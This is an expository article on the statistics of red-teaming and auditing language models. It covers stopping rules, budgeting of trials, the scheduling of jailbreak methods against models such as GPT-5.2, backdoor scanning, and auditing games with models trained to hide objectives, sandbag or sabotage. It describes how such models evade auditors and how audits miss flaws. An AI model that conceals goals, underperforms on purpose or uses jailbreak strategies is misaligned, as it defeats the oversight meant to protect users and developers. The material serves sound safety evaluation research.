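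### An audit for swapped models

A sequential test on a real language model has to work even though nobody knows the hit rate in advance. Companies that resell access to other companies' models may send some requests to a cheaper model without saying so. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit designed to detect this by asking the service for random digits or coin flips. Models' answers to such requests have characteristic biases, so a classifier trained on replies from known models can flag replies that are untypical of the advertised model.

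Suppose the reseller diverts a share ε of requests, and the classifier flags a diverted reply with probability q. If the classifier never flags an honest reply, each query has an ε × q chance of producing a hit. Zhang and colleagues show that, to keep the miss probability at δ, an auditor who stops at the first hit needs at most

ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

queries, rounded up. This is nearly the same as the cap from Wald's test with a perfect judge. In one of their examples, a reseller serves a compressed version of a small model for 10% of requests, and the classifier flags 42% of the replies from the compressed version. The formula gives 72 queries for a 5% miss probability.

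The classifier sometimes flags honest replies, so the risk of a false accusation grows with every query. To keep that risk below 5% over 50 queries, the auditor needs a classifier that flags no more than one honest reply in 1,000. Confirming such a low rate may take thousands of queries to the genuine model beforehand. If the classifier raises no false alarms on 1,000 honest replies, the auditor can justify a first-hit search of only 16 queries. With 3,000 honest replies the limit is 50 queries, and with 10,000 it is 166.

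Zhang and colleagues also tried two sequential tests, an e-process and Wald's test, with α at 5% and a limit of 200 queries. They simulated 2,000 streams of replies in which 30% of the replies came from a substitute for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The substitute was another size of Qwen3, a more distinct model, or, as a deliberately weak case, the same model at a slightly different temperature (the setting that controls how varied replies are).

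The e-process stopped after about 28 queries on average for the other Qwen3 size and 68 for the more distinct model, and it detected each more than 99% of the time. When every reply came from the substitute, the average number of queries fell to about 8 and 17. In the weak case, the e-process raised an alarm in 0.95% of streams and almost always ran to query 200. On honest streams, the false-alarm rate was 0.45% for the e-process and 2.35% for Wald's test.

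An auditor who reached query 200 therefore couldn't tell an honest service from one that was mixing in something hard to detect. Missing a temperature change does no harm here, since Zhang and colleagues don't count it as cheating, but a subtle substitution could produce the same result. They describe this outcome as the sequential equivalent of "indeterminate", which is more accurate than "clean".

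Instead of a sequential test, the main version of IRIS uses a pilot study to fix the number of queries before it sends any to the suspect service, so that a client can price the audit and contest it beforehand. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could combine the two methods by using that number as the limit for a sequential test.

Their own check shows that a budget of this kind can miss its target. They estimated the hit rates from about 33 replies per pair of models, then set budgets that should have caught a 30% diversion 90% of the time. The audits averaged 112 queries and caught the diversion 73% of the time, and only 18% of the pairs reached the 90% target. The formula for the budget was correct, but the estimates they put into it were too rough.

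### A search that stopped after eight trials

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, tested stopping rules on a search that probably had nothing to find. A language model proposed strategies for trading shares, tried each one on past prices, and used the results to propose the next. With enough attempts, some strategy will look profitable by luck, so after every trial the system calculated a "bar", an estimate of the best score luck alone would produce, given how many strategies it had tried and how widely their scores varied.

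One stopping rule ended the search when the bar had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. Another gave the search a budget of 100 units. Each trial used one unit, each new best strategy that cleared the bar added 20, and the search ended when the budget ran out or after 100 new strategies.

Gençay ran each rule three times. The rule based on the bar stopped after eight or nine trials, at a cost of about $0.10 per run. The purse rule used the full budget of 103 trials, including a few starting strategies, and a full-length run cost about $1.80. Neither rule produced a strategy that cleared the bar at the end. On later price data that the search had not used, returns from both rules' strategies were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

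The comparison is weaker evidence against adaptive budgets than it seems, because the purse rule had no chance to stop the search early. At one unit per trial, a purse of 100 units lasts at least 100 trials, and rewards extend it further, but the search was already limited to 100 new strategies. A smaller purse might have saved trials. Gençay found that changing the size of the reward made no difference, but did not test a smaller starting purse.

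It is also unclear how many real discoveries the quicker rule would miss. The experiment included no strategy that Gençay knew to be profitable, so it could not show how many an early stop would miss. In the running example, a team that gave up after eight trials would miss 85% of flawed models. The bar-based rule resembles a futility stop, but nobody has measured how much it reduces power. A researcher could do so by planting profitable strategies in the data and counting how many the search abandoned.

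Gençay did examine another weakness, that a searcher can influence a stopping rule that depends on the searcher's own results. Adding mediocre near-copies of earlier strategies makes the scores less varied, which lowers the bar even as the number of trials rises. When Gençay inserted 30 such copies into recorded searches, the bar fell every time. Preventing the bar from ever falling removed the effect. An automated auditor could similarly distort its stopping rule if it padded a search with easy variations on prompts that had already failed, since near-duplicates raise the trial count without adding much evidence.

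## How should effort be divided among prompts, attacks and models?

A red team may have thousands of prompts, dozens of attack methods and several models to test, and every trial it uses on one leaves fewer for the others.

A team that knows the odds can easily divide its effort. Suppose it has 400 trials for two models, one with a 30% chance of being flawed and the other with a 3% chance, and that either flaw would have the running example's hit rate, q, of 2%. The team can expect to miss the fewest flaws if it chooses the number of trials for each model, n, so that prior × (1 − q)^n is the same for both. The model with the 30% chance then gets 257 trials and the other gets 143. Over 1,000 such pairs, this split would miss about 3.3 flaws, compared with about 5.8 for an even split. The gap of 114 trials stays the same however large the total budget, so even a tenfold difference in the odds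 doesn't justify neglecting the model less likely to be flawed.

The team usually doesn't know these odds, so it has to divide the remaining trials using early results or results from similar tests.

### Stopping once an estimate is precise

Most evaluations run every prompt the same number of times. AISI's tool optstop, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), instead stops testing the parts of an evaluation that have already given a clear answer. As results arrive, it calculates a credible interval for the success rate, a range that contains the true rate with a chosen probability (97% by default) if the statistical model is right. It stops when the interval is narrower than a width the user has set. A width of 0.05 gives an estimate precise to about 2.5 percentage points either way.

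The tool can stop repeating a single prompt or stop testing a whole group of prompts, such as one model's run on one task. For groups, it uses a hierarchical statistical model, which treats the prompts' success rates as different but related, so the estimate for a prompt with few trials also uses results from the others. If an interval is narrowing too slowly to reach the target width, a fallback rule fits a straight line to its recent widths and stops testing when the line is almost flat.

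Pilditch tested optstop on pass/fail scores, 0-to-10 ratings and continuous scores, each at low, middle and high levels of performance. Each of the nine tests had about 200 prompts, repeated ten times, for about 2,000 trials. The tests ran in full while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping points differed from the final scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

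The percentage saved depends on how many trials the evaluator planned. On hard maths problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 5% of the time, the tool would have stopped after 318 trials, a saving of 84%. If the evaluator had planned 400 trials, stopping at the same point would have saved only 20%. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a plain-language account of the tool, also warns that leaner evaluations may save less.

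The trials that optstop saves can go to estimates that are still uncertain. For pass/fail scores, these are mostly rates near one half. GPT-4o got about half of a set of difficult science questions right, and the tool needed 815 trials to settle that rate, against 318 for the maths problems. This is an odd priority for a red team, because it puts more effort into behaviours that have already appeared hundreds of times than into behaviours that have never appeared.

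### When every trial fails

A run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval. Suppose a team starts with a flat prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then sees n failures and no hits. The 97% interval with equal tails has a width of

0.985^(1/(n+1)) − 0.015^(1/(n+1))

This falls below 0.05 after 81 failures. In the running example, a team that stopped there would miss 19% of flawed models, compared with 1.8% if it ran all 200 trials.

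As AISI acknowledges, stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, since a single one may be the whole point of the test. The tool therefore has a safeguard for estimated success rates below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to shrink to 0.01. With the flat prior, that takes 416 failures. (optstop uses equal tails for single prompts. For groups it uses the narrowest interval that holds 97% of the probability, which would lower the two counts to 68 and 348.)

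After 416 failures, the 95% upper bound on the hit rate is still about 0.7%. But the safeguard would at least prevent the team in the running example from stopping early, because it has only 200 trials.

Pilditch notes that the main validation never triggered the safeguard, because its lowest success rate was about 5%. A separate test used simulated pass/fail data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the multiplier of five, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. With multipliers of 10 and 50, it used between 1,590 and 1,920 of the 2,000 available trials, and the estimate improved very little.

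For this test, Pilditch raised the safeguard's activation threshold from 1% to 10%, which may have made the safeguard look more reliable than it is at its default setting. If the tool compares its current estimate with the threshold, an estimate of 2.7% after 120 trials is too high to activate the safeguard at 1%, and the evaluation could stop there.

None of the simulated models in that test had a success rate of zero. Another of Pilditch's simulations did include a rate of zero, and the tool's intervals never contained the true rate. One reason is that the tool's model for groups doesn't let any prompt's success rate fall below about 0.25%, which keeps the calculation stable. It therefore can't represent a flaw that appears once in 10,000 trials, or the absence of a flaw.

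None of this matters much if the aim is to estimate how often a known behaviour occurs, which optstop looks well suited to do. But a precise estimate of a low rate is not evidence that the flaw is absent, so a team searching for a flaw shouldn't stop just because the interval around its estimate is narrow.

### Limits set in advance for each prompt

Instead of estimating a rate, a team can predict how long it would have to wait for a hit. The method in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* gives each new prompt a lower bound on that wait, such as 300 replies, and aims for 90% of these bounds to hold. It works as follows:

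1. The team collects many replies to a set of training prompts (500 per prompt in the experiments) and trains a predictor of waiting times.
2. It sets aside other prompts to check the predictions, with a total budget of B replies.
3. It gives each of these prompts a limit, based on the predicted waiting time, and a probability of being sampled. A random draw then decides whether the prompt gets replies up to its limit or none at all.
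4. It calculates how often an unsafe reply arrived before the predicted bound. A prompt that had a one in four chance of being sampled counts four times, to make up for similar prompts that the draw left out.
5. It chooses the highest set of bounds for which this weighted failure rate stays within 10%.

The draw is all or nothing because a run that stops before the bound without an unsafe reply can't show whether the bound holds.

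Large weights make the check noisy, so the method chooses sampling probabilities that minimise the average weight. If s is a prompt's chance of being sampled, this means minimising the average of 1/s while keeping the sum of s × limit within B. The solution is to make s proportional to 1/√limit, up to a maximum of 1. A prompt with 100 times the limit of another should therefore be sampled a tenth as often, but it still gets ten times as many replies on average.

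Suppose one prompt has a limit of 100 replies, another has a limit of 10,000, and the team has a budget of 1,100 replies for the pair. The best plan always samples the first prompt and samples the second one time in ten, which gives an average weight of 5.5. If the team instead reserved 550 replies for each prompt, the first could use only 100 of them, the second would have a one in 18 chance of being sampled, and the average weight would rise to 9.6.

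The method's guarantee holds for any language model and doesn't depend on the predictor being accurate. It also doesn't require replies to the same prompt to be independent, as the (1 − q)^n formula does. But it gets weaker as the largest weight, w, grows. With n prompts for checking, and a chance δ of drawing misleading ones, the share of bounds that hold is at least

90% − √((2w² + 5)/n × ln(1/δ))

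With 20,000 prompts, a largest weight of 10 and δ at 10%, this guarantees only about 75%.

The bounds did much better than that in practice. In the experiment, the small open model Llama 3.2 1B completed 99,442 sentences from a dataset designed to measure toxicity, producing about 30 million replies. At every budget, close to 90% of the bounds held. Without the checking stage, the bounds were too cautious.

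A team can't use these bounds to show that a prompt is safe. No bound can exceed the largest limit the team set, which was below 2,400 replies in the experiment, so even a prompt that never produces an unsafe reply gets a finite bound. The 90% is also an average over all prompts, so if the team stops testing the prompts with the highest bounds, it can't assume that 90% of those bounds hold.

### Limits that respond to results

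The proof behind the guarantee requires that, for a given prompt, the limit be independent of when the first unsafe reply will come. It therefore doesn't allow a tester to extend the limit because a reply came close to being unsafe. Fixing every limit in advance seems wasteful in such cases, since the tester will naturally want to continue.

Suppose half of all runs show a warning sign at reply 10 and turn unsafe at reply 15, while the other half show no warning and stay safe. If a tester continues past reply 10 only after a warning, every run that reaches reply 15 turns unsafe. The failure rate among those runs is 100%, although the true rate is 50%.

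The tester can correct this with a random draw. Suppose the tester continues every run with a warning and a random one in five of the rest, and counts each run drawn this way five times. In 100 runs, 50 have warnings and turn unsafe. The tester continues ten of the other 50, which stay safe and count as 50 safe runs. This gives the correct failure rate of 50%. The chance of continuing a run can depend on anything the tester has already seen, as long as the tester knows that chance and it is never zero. If the tester never continued runs without warnings, no weighting could show how they would have ended.

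*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses the same kind of weighting for AI agents that receive tasks one after another. Its method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent will need to complete each task. The method is designed to make a chosen share of these bounds, such as 90%, hold over a series of tasks.

Checking every bound would take a lot of computation, because the agent might have to keep working long after its user had given up. PROBE therefore decides at random whether to run the agent up to the bound. The chance of running it depends on earlier results, what is known about the current task, and the remaining budget, but never falls below a fixed minimum. Because the decision is random, each limit can respond to earlier results while staying independent of how the current task would turn out.

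PROBE also uses predictions to make the weighted results less noisy. Suppose it predicts that a bound has an 8% chance of failing, and there is a 25% chance that it will check. It then records

- 0.08 if it doesn't check
- 0.08 × (1 − 4) = −0.24 if it checks and the bound holds
- 4 − 0.24 = 3.76 if it checks and the bound fails

If the true chance of failure is m, the average of these values is

0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × (−0.24) + 0.25 × m × 4 = m

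The 8% cancels out, so the average is correct even if the prediction is wrong. A good prediction makes the individual values vary less. PROBE raises its later bounds when a value is above the permitted failure rate and lowers them when a value is below it.

Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software engineering, information retrieval and instruction-following tasks. Its bounds were tighter than those from an existing method adapted to the same problem, and the share of bounds that held was closer to the target.

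A red team could apply the same method to the time until the first hit, but it would have to carefully choose the minimum chance that a run continues. A run with a 1% chance of continuing counts 100 times if it continues, so a single hit could greatly change the estimate. Raising the minimum to 20% limits the weight to five, but the team then has to continue at least one in five of the runs that look unpromising.

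### Moving effort to promising places

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between trying different machines and playing the one that has paid best so far.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, applied this idea to image classifiers, which label pictures. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model. It makes the model give the wrong label when a picture contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Whoever scans the model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or which label the trigger would produce.

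Earlier scanners went through the labels one by one, looking for the smallest pattern that would make the model give each label. An unusually small pattern suggested a backdoor. But some backdoors affect only pictures from one class, so a full scan also has to test every pair of classes. A model with N classes then has

N + N(N − 1) = N²

possibilities to test, or 529 for a model with 23 classes. One scanner, Neural Cleanse, couldn't finish a 23-class model within 15 hours.

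A quicker version kept only the most promising labels after ten steps. Its accuracy averaged just 58% on models from the first four rounds of TrojAI, a US government programme that ran backdoor-detection competitions. In one model, the true label still looked worse than most others after ten steps, so the scanner dropped it.

Shen and colleagues' scanner, K-Arm, first screens out unnecessary possibilities and tests each of the rest for two rounds. It then works on one at a time, favouring those whose pattern has been shrinking fastest. The choice is partly random, so K-Arm can return to a possibility that started badly. For a harmless label, the pattern often shrinks at first and then stalls, and K-Arm switches to another possibility. The scan ends when a pattern is small enough or time runs out.

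K-Arm was 20% to 31% more accurate than three earlier scanners. It was also between a few times and orders of magnitude faster than other scanners that search for patterns in this way. But it isn't guaranteed to reach the right label before time runs out. It also stops early only if it finds a small enough pattern, which on a clean model would be a false alarm.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the TrojAI programme's final report, describes this kind of search as arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, although it takes a lot of computation. For large language models, however, the report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because these models accept so many possible inputs and their triggers can be so subtle.

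K-Arm can start from a complete list of possibilities because a classifier has a fixed set of labels, but nobody has a complete list of the triggers or secret loyalties a language model might have.

K-Arm also benefits from an early sign of progress, because the pattern shrinks long before the scan succeeds. A red team whose judge doesn't report near misses can learn only from failures, which can help it decide where to look less but can't show where the flaw is.

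### Ordering a fixed set of tests

Results from earlier tests can provide some of the missing guidance. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to choose from a library of 30 known jailbreak methods when the evaluator can make at most five attempts on each harmful request and stops at the first success.

The study compares three sources of information for deciding the order. The first is how often each jailbreak method succeeded on a separate set of 50 requests. The second is a language model, GPT-4o, which reads short descriptions of the methods and judges which ones suit the request and the model under test. The third is the results from earlier requests in the same evaluation.

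| Model tested | Order based on | Success within 1 attempt | Within 3 | Within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Past success | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | Past success | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | Past success and GPT-4o's opinion | 39% | 74% | 79% |

Most of the benefit came from using past success. Using past success alone left almost no room for improvement on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and adding GPT-4o's opinion helped only a little on GPT-5.2. The opinion was more useful when the researchers added defences to GPT-5.2. With a defence called Backtranslation, it raised the success rate by 19 percentage points for one attempt and 5 points for five attempts. With LlamaGuard, the gains were 2 and 9 points.

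Live feedback helped most when a defence had made the old ranking unreliable. Thompson sampling, one of the study's methods, gives each jailbreak method a beta distribution for its success rate. It treats the past success rate as if it came from five trials, then adds an imaginary success and failure. A jailbreak method with a 60% past success rate therefore starts with Beta(4, 3), which has a mean of 57%.

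Before each request, Thompson sampling draws a random rate from every distribution and ranks the jailbreak methods by these draws. It updates the distributions after the request. Ten straight failures would reduce the mean in this example from 57% to 24%. A jailbreak method that had never succeeded would start at 14%, so Thompson sampling would still try it occasionally.

Another of the study's methods combines all three sources but gives live feedback much less influence. Each jailbreak method gets between 1 and 30 points for its place in GPT-4o's ranking, plus

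ln((1 + successes) / (1 + failures))

Twenty straight failures lower a score by only about three points, or three places in the ranking. If GPT-4o gave the same ranking every time and every attempt failed, the evaluator would try only nine of the 30 jailbreak methods over 100 requests.

Ranking by past success alone covers even less, because the order never changes. The evaluator tries the same five jailbreak methods on every request and never runs the other 25, so if all five fail, the evaluator still doesn't know whether any of the others would work.

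Trying jailbreak methods in a better order saves attempts only when one of the methods succeeds. When the evaluator ranked methods by past success, all five attempts failed for 23% of requests to GPT-5.2. Those requests accounted for 40% to 46% of all attempts, and trying the same five methods in a different order would have saved none of those attempts.

### Following early signs or covering everything

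K-Arm and Thompson sampling both randomly give some effort to possibilities that look unpromising, and PROBE sets a minimum probability of checking each task. A red team has to decide how much effort to reserve for such possibilities.

Suppose a team has 200 trials to spread over ten subject areas. If there is a flaw, it is in one of them, and each trial in that area has a 10% chance of exposing it. Early on, an odd reply makes one area look suspicious. The table shows the chance of finding the flaw, if it exists, under different splits. The last column shows how high the probability that the flaw is in the suspicious area must be for that split to do better than an even one.

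| Trials in the suspicious area | Trials in each other area | Chance of finding the flaw if it is in the suspicious area | Chance if it is in another area | Needed to beat an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 88% | 88% | – |
| 47 | 17 | 99% | 83% | 28% |
| 101 | 11 | over 99.9% | 69% | 61% |
| 200 | 0 | over 99.9% | 0% | 88% |

Even a fairly weak sign of a flaw justifies extra trials, but only a limited number. Raising the suspicious area to 47 trials would almost certainly expose a flaw there and takes just three trials from each of the other areas. Raising it to 101 adds less than one percentage point to the chance of finding a flaw there, but makes a flaw anywhere else much easier to miss. If the team can estimate how much the strange reply changes the probability of a flaw, the index rule from search theory gives the best split. Otherwise, the team could set a minimum number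 of trials for every area before starting and use the rest to follow up anything suspicious.

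## How can an auditor tell whether the search would have found the target?

All the calculations so far need a hit rate, which a team has to guess when it is looking for a flaw it has never seen. In the running example, 200 trials catch 98% of flawed models if the flaw appears in 2% of trials and the judge never misses it. A real team can't assume either, so it needs to measure its *sensitivity*, the share of real flaws that its whole procedure, including the judge, finds within the budget.

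An empty search multiplies the odds that a flaw exists by 1 − s, where s is the search's sensitivity. With a 10% prior, an empty search with 50% sensitivity leaves a 5.3% chance of a flaw. At 10% sensitivity, the chance is still 9.1%, so the team has learned almost nothing.

### Planting faults

Software engineers have a way of measuring this, called fault seeding. Someone plants known faults in a program without telling the testers where they are. The share of planted faults that the testers find is then an estimate of the share of real faults they find. If they find s of the S planted faults, along with n real ones, the estimated number of real faults in the program is

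n × S / s

Suppose the testers find 15 of 20 planted faults and six real ones. They seem to be finding three quarters of the faults, so the program probably had about 6 × 20/15 = 8 real faults, of which two are still unfound.

The estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, but they may well be easier, because people tend to invent faults that people would think to look for. If the testers find real faults at half the rate of planted ones, the program had 16 real faults and ten remain, but the counts of 15 planted and six real faults found would be the same.

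When the testers find no real faults, n is zero and the formula gives zero, whether they found 15 of the planted faults or only one. Seeding still gives the team an estimate of the search's sensitivity, which it can combine with its prior. Finding 15 of 20 planted faults suggests a sensitivity of 75%, so a search that finds no real faults would lower a 10% prior probability of a flaw to 2.7%. But with only 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 51% to 91%, so the remaining chance of a flaw could be anywhere from 5.2% down to 1%.

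Demonstrating high sensitivity takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a search's miss rate is no higher than the running example assumes, a team would have to plant about 170 flaws and find every one. This number comes from applying the zero-hit bound to misses instead of hits. With language models, the team usually has to train a separate model for each planted flaw.

### Auditing games

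Marks and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to alignment audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the way training scores a model's answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three teams found it.

That is encouraging, but all four teams examined the same model, so we learn something about how much teams differ and very little about how much flaws do. People also can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer.

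Automated auditors can replay a game as often as researchers like. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that solved the same game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If four runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 43%. So if the pool held more than four runs, either their failures were correlated or the pooling step missed some correct answers.

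Even these figures may overstate how well the agent performs, since Anthropic had used the game while developing it. A second agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying, found seven of ten planted behaviours. It produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to read, so its sensitivity depends partly on that reader.

### What AuditBench measured

AuditBench, the set of 56 models with planted behaviours, varies both the behaviour and the way researchers planted it. For each of the 14 behaviours, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The stronger method, KTO, also penalises examples of confession.

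The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and an audit succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. The last column below gives the probability that a flaw remains after an empty search, calculated from some of the results and the running example's 10% prior. This calculation assumes that somebody checks the agent's guesses and rejects the wrong ones.

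| Tools and models | Audits that found the behaviour | Chance of a flaw after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with generated inputs, document-trained models, weaker concealment | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Text completion with generated inputs, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Chat plus Petri transcripts, all models | 30.9% | 7.1% |
| Average over all tools, conversation-trained models, stronger concealment | 22.2% | 8.0% |

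The best tool used a helper model to write up to 100 varied inputs at a time. It did extremely well on document-trained models, which had learned their behaviour from the same kind of plain text that the tool gives them to continue. Its gains were modest on conversation-trained models and largely disappeared when those models had the stronger concealment. On that hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

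This is a measured example of the weakness of fault seeding. The behaviours were the same across the groups, but sensitivity varied by more than a factor of two depending on how researchers planted them. A tool can be much better at detecting the planting than at detecting the flaw. Nobody knows which group, if any, resembles a flaw that arises accidentally in ordinary training, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend staying uncertain about this and testing on many kinds of model.

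The bias could also run in either direction. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this sort changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, which may make planted behaviours easier to find. But a red team that trains a model to fool auditors may produce behaviour that is harder to detect than one that arose by accident.

Averages also hide large differences between behaviours. On the document-trained models with weaker concealment, the chat-only agent identified a bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16. With generated inputs, two of the tools found it in 15. Such differences can limit how much repeating an audit improves sensitivity. If every flaw had a 35.5% chance of being found, two independent audits would find 58% of flaws. If the agent always finds certain flaws and never finds the others, the second audit adds nothing. AuditBench falls somewhere between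 these two cases, so a team should check which planted behaviours its auditor missed every time.

It should also measure the whole procedure, because an agent can fail to use a good tool or to follow up on its results. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a plain version of the text-completion tool, it never used the tool. In another case, a tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to programming-competition formats, a strong clue to a planted habit of cheating on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A team that had checked only whether its tools produced relevant evidence would have overestimated the audit's sensitivity.

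### What happens on sound models

An auditor who declares every model flawed has a sensitivity of 100%. To catch this, a study needs clean controls, meaning models with nothing planted in them. If f is the share of sound models that the auditor wrongly flags, then

- a clean verdict multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − s) / (1 − f)
- a "flawed" verdict multiplies them by s / f

With s at 58% and f at 10%, a "clean" verdict lowers a 10% prior probability of a flaw to 4.9%, and a "flawed" verdict raises it to 39%. If f equals s, neither verdict changes the prior.

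Most of the published sensitivities come without a false-alarm rate, f. The game run by Marks and colleagues had no clean control, so it doesn't provide that rate or a comparison of the effort that sound and flawed models need. AuditBench provides neither. It used the untrained base model only to measure how often each behaviour occurs naturally, and the agent never audited that model. The agent also had to submit ten guesses whatever it had seen, with no penalty for wrong ones. Every run had the same limit of 25,000 tokens, so effort could hardly depend on whether there was something to find.

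One of Anthropic's agents distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. But researchers had told the agent which behaviour to test for, so its job was much easier than an open search.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so this tests the easy case. With only two benign models, the result is also compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

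The most demanding test of false alarms comes from AISI. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models and another team audited them. Two of the five were sandbagging, meaning they hid their abilities by underperforming on tests. The other three were benign, but the first team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The auditors could compare each model with a weaker one that they knew to be sound.

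The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase and classified one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. They then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training exposed Cedar and cleared one benign model, but the auditors also abandoned their one correct answer from the first phase and finished with two right out of five.

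The auditors' stated probabilities were probably exaggerated, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, because the rules rewarded confident answers. But one of the false alarms is hard to dismiss as exaggeration. The model called Yew was a copy of the trusted comparison model, with inactive layers added to make it look bigger. The auditors expected a bigger model to be more capable, and gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging.

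| Test | Flawed models found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, practice game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the practice game, which took 40 person-hours, the auditors raised no false alarms about the benign models, which had no planted oddities. So the auditors' trouble came largely from opponents who were trying to mislead them, which most developers don't do. Still, ordinary models have plenty of odd habits. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to establish a precise error rate.

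The time limits covered all five models together, so we can't tell from them whether sound models took longer to audit. But the auditors ran out of time before they could try training on Yew, and later analysis suggests that the training would probably have lowered their suspicion. Yew needed extra effort because something had looked suspicious and the auditors had to rule it out, so a sound model can take a lot of work to audit even when the search turns something up.

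A model whose flaws are supposedly known can also have flaws its makers don't know about. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. In a fifth of the transcripts, the model under audit continued past the end of its answer and invented the user's next message. The cause was a mistake in the KTO training data, so the team retrained the affected models and repeated its experiments. The team couldn't reliably reproduce the scan's other findings in about 17,000 fresh samples. Those findings may have been chance oddities, as the team suggests, but a real flaw that appears in fewer than 1% of samples would look much the same.

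### When the judge is wrong

The judge's mistakes count against sensitivity as well. If the judge misses a share m of real hits, the effective hit rate falls from q to q × (1 − m), and the team needs about

N / (1 − m)

trials to keep the miss probability it planned for.

Timm and colleagues measured m for the automated judge behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. Members of FAR.AI's red team read 600 replies and decided which were real jailbreaks. Where a person and the judge disagreed, reviewers labelled the reply again without seeing either verdict. The final counts were:

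| Model | Real jailbreaks the judge missed | Other replies the judge wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 of 85 (24.7%) | 4 of 87 (4.6%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 37 of 161 (23.0%) | 2 of 67 (3.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | none to miss | 2 of 100 (2.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none to miss | 0 of 100 |
| All four | 58 of 246 (23.6%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |

With Gemini's figure, the running example's hit rate falls from 2% to about 1.5%. A 200-trial search then misses 4.8% of flawed models instead of 1.8%, and the team needs 267 trials to get back to 1.8%, which is a manageable increase. But Gemini's figure varied by subject, from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology, where the team would need about 300 trials.

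The true correction may be much larger because, for Gemini and Grok, FAR.AI chose roughly equal numbers of replies that the judge had and hadn't flagged. Of the 206 unflagged replies, 58 (28%) were real jailbreaks. Suppose the judge flags only a fifth of replies in the full test. Unflagged replies would then be four times as common as flagged ones, and if 28% of them were still jailbreaks, the judge would miss about 54% of all real jailbreaks. The running example would then need about 435 trials. The second round of labelling also covered only disagreements, so it could lower the measured error but not raise it.

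A judge's errors on single replies can have a larger effect when a hit depends on many replies, as it does under FAR.AI's 75% standard for universal jailbreaks. If the judge missed a quarter of successes evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 68% and wouldn't count, and one that worked every time would barely pass. The judge passed hundreds of attacks on Gemini, so its misses can't be spread that evenly, but attacks near the 75% mark have probably gone uncounted.

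Timm and colleagues accept that their test may undercount jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models because the judge's error rates are similar. For misses, the only evidence for this comes from Gemini and Grok. The sample contained no real jailbreaks from the other two models, so it can't be used to estimate how often the judge would miss one. This matters most when a search finds nothing, because the result then depends on the judge not having missed any jailbreaks. The human readers do offer some reassurance, since they found no jailbreaks in 100 randomly chosen replies from each of those two models. By the zero-hit bound, jailbreaks made up at most about 3% of either model's replies.

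The judge also produces false positives, wrongly flagging two of 200 replies (1%) on those two models. At that rate, a 200-trial search of a sound model has an 87% chance of producing at least one false hit. In the running example, the first hit the judge reports would be about 12 times as likely to be false as real.

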